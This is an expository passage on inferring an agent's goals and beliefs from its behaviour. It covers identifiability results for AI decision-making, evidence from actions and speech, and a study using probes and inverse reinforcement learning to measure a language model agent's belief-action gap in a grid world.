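An observer who knows an agent's goal and that the agent acts optimally may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments to get the best outcome for patients. The system has learned exactly what happens to the current patients under each treatment. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose if every patient also took a drug that gave them healthy blood pressure.

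Without the drug, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The other 60 per cent may differ in hidden ways, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment with healthy blood pressure. The system must have some belief about this, but its past choices do not reveal it. It might expect treatment 1 to raise the success rate by as much as 0.8 compared with treatment 0, or to lower it by as much as 0.4, and both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen.

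Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in such cases. Some other decision must be better under every world model that fits the data. In the example, the smallest advantage that the system could expect from treatment 1 is

P₁(healthy, works) + P₀(healthy, fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under treatments 1 and 0 among the present patients. If 90 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, the result would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. The observer would then know that the system will choose treatment 1, whatever it believes about the rest. An observer can learn more from an agent's past behaviour when the new environment more closely resembles situations the agent has often met.

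### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

When two hypotheses predict the same actions, the observer can look for a situation where they predict different ones. Amin and Singh (2016), as summarised by Armstrong and Mindermann, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about rewards. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which action is best, so the first kind is harmless. An observer can resolve the second kind by watching an optimal agent in a sufficiently wide range of environments. Under the Boltzmann-type rule, two environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. In the café example, the diverted path provides the second environment, because r and r_h predict different walks there.

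These results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans and that the agent knows how each environment works. In the coffee and tea problem, showing the agent where the drinks are would help the observer, but moving them without the agent seeing would not. Once both agent and observer know that coffee is on the left, the next walk to the left raises the probability that the agent wants coffee from 0.50 to 0.90. The observer can calculate in advance that revealing the drinks is worthwhile, because another walk under the old conditions would provide no information about the goal, while a walk after revealing them would provide about 0.53 bits on average. Complete certainty about two equally probable goals would require one bit.

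An observer can also create such situations while working with the agent. A robot that waits for a critical decision point may wait a long time, so *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* proposes that the robot instead influence what the person does. For instance, if the robot carried the cups to opposite ends of a table, the person's next step would be informative about their goal.

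Speech is another source of evidence. Suppose the agent has walked left once and then asks for coffee, and people name the drink they want 95 per cent of the time. The probability that it wants coffee rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The probability that it believes coffee is on the left also rises, from 0.50 to 0.86, because the walk had already linked the belief to the goal. CLIPS, a 2024 system for assisting people, similarly combines evidence from instructions and actions. An instruction such as "come this way" would not have helped here, since someone who wanted tea would be just as likely to say it.

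Inferring goals from what people say also requires a likelihood for their statements, which depends on assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Statements are still useful because people often make different errors when describing a goal than when pursuing it.

### Wrong beliefs, odd preferences or a failure to act on them

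When the agent is a computer program, an observer can also look inside it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The model received a complete text map before each move and wrote out its reasoning. When it made a bad move, it might have misjudged its position, valued the wrong outcome, or failed to act on accurate beliefs and sensible values.

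The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions. To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read its position and the status of the key and door from its internal activity. They estimated its values by inverse reinforcement learning, using a Boltzmann rule that looked one step ahead. They then divided the expected loss from each move into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the state

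A move's expected loss has two parts. The first, the belief–action gap, is how much worse the move is than the best move given the estimated beliefs. The second is the average gain from choosing the best move for the true state instead of the best move given those beliefs. Suppose the beliefs assign equal probability to two cells. Moving up is worth 10 in the first cell and 0 in the second, while moving right is worth 4 and 8. Moving right is better on average, by 6 to 5. Choosing the best move for each cell would average 9. Moving up therefore has an expected loss of 4, of which 1 is the belief–action gap and 3 comes from uncertainty about the state.

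The table compares moves that the researchers forced the model to make immediately with those it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. More accurate beliefs about its position therefore do not seem to explain why the model acted more consistently.

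The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers inferred the model's values from the same kind of behaviour they used the gap to judge. The values fitted to moves made before reasoning predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves in new cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. A large gap could therefore mean that the model failed to act on its values or that the estimated values were wrong. The researchers fitted a separate set of values to moves made after reasoning, which predicted 45.2 per cent, so part of the fall in the gap may reflect this better fit.

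Asking the model direct questions gave some evidence that did not depend on the inferred values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The move it preferred changed 682 times as it reasoned, but the accuracy of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. Mistaken beliefs about the map, at least those the model could report, therefore explain few of these changes.

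Okcu and colleagues altered the model's written reasoning to find out what influences its choice of move. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice always switched its preference when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence switched the preference in 9.6 per cent of cases. Steering the model's internal activity towards a particular move worked 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than a random change of the same size. The written reasoning clearly affects what the model does. But a sentence saying that a move is correct could change the model's beliefs, its values or simply the action it copies, so the experiment does not determine which of the three explains a particular bad move.
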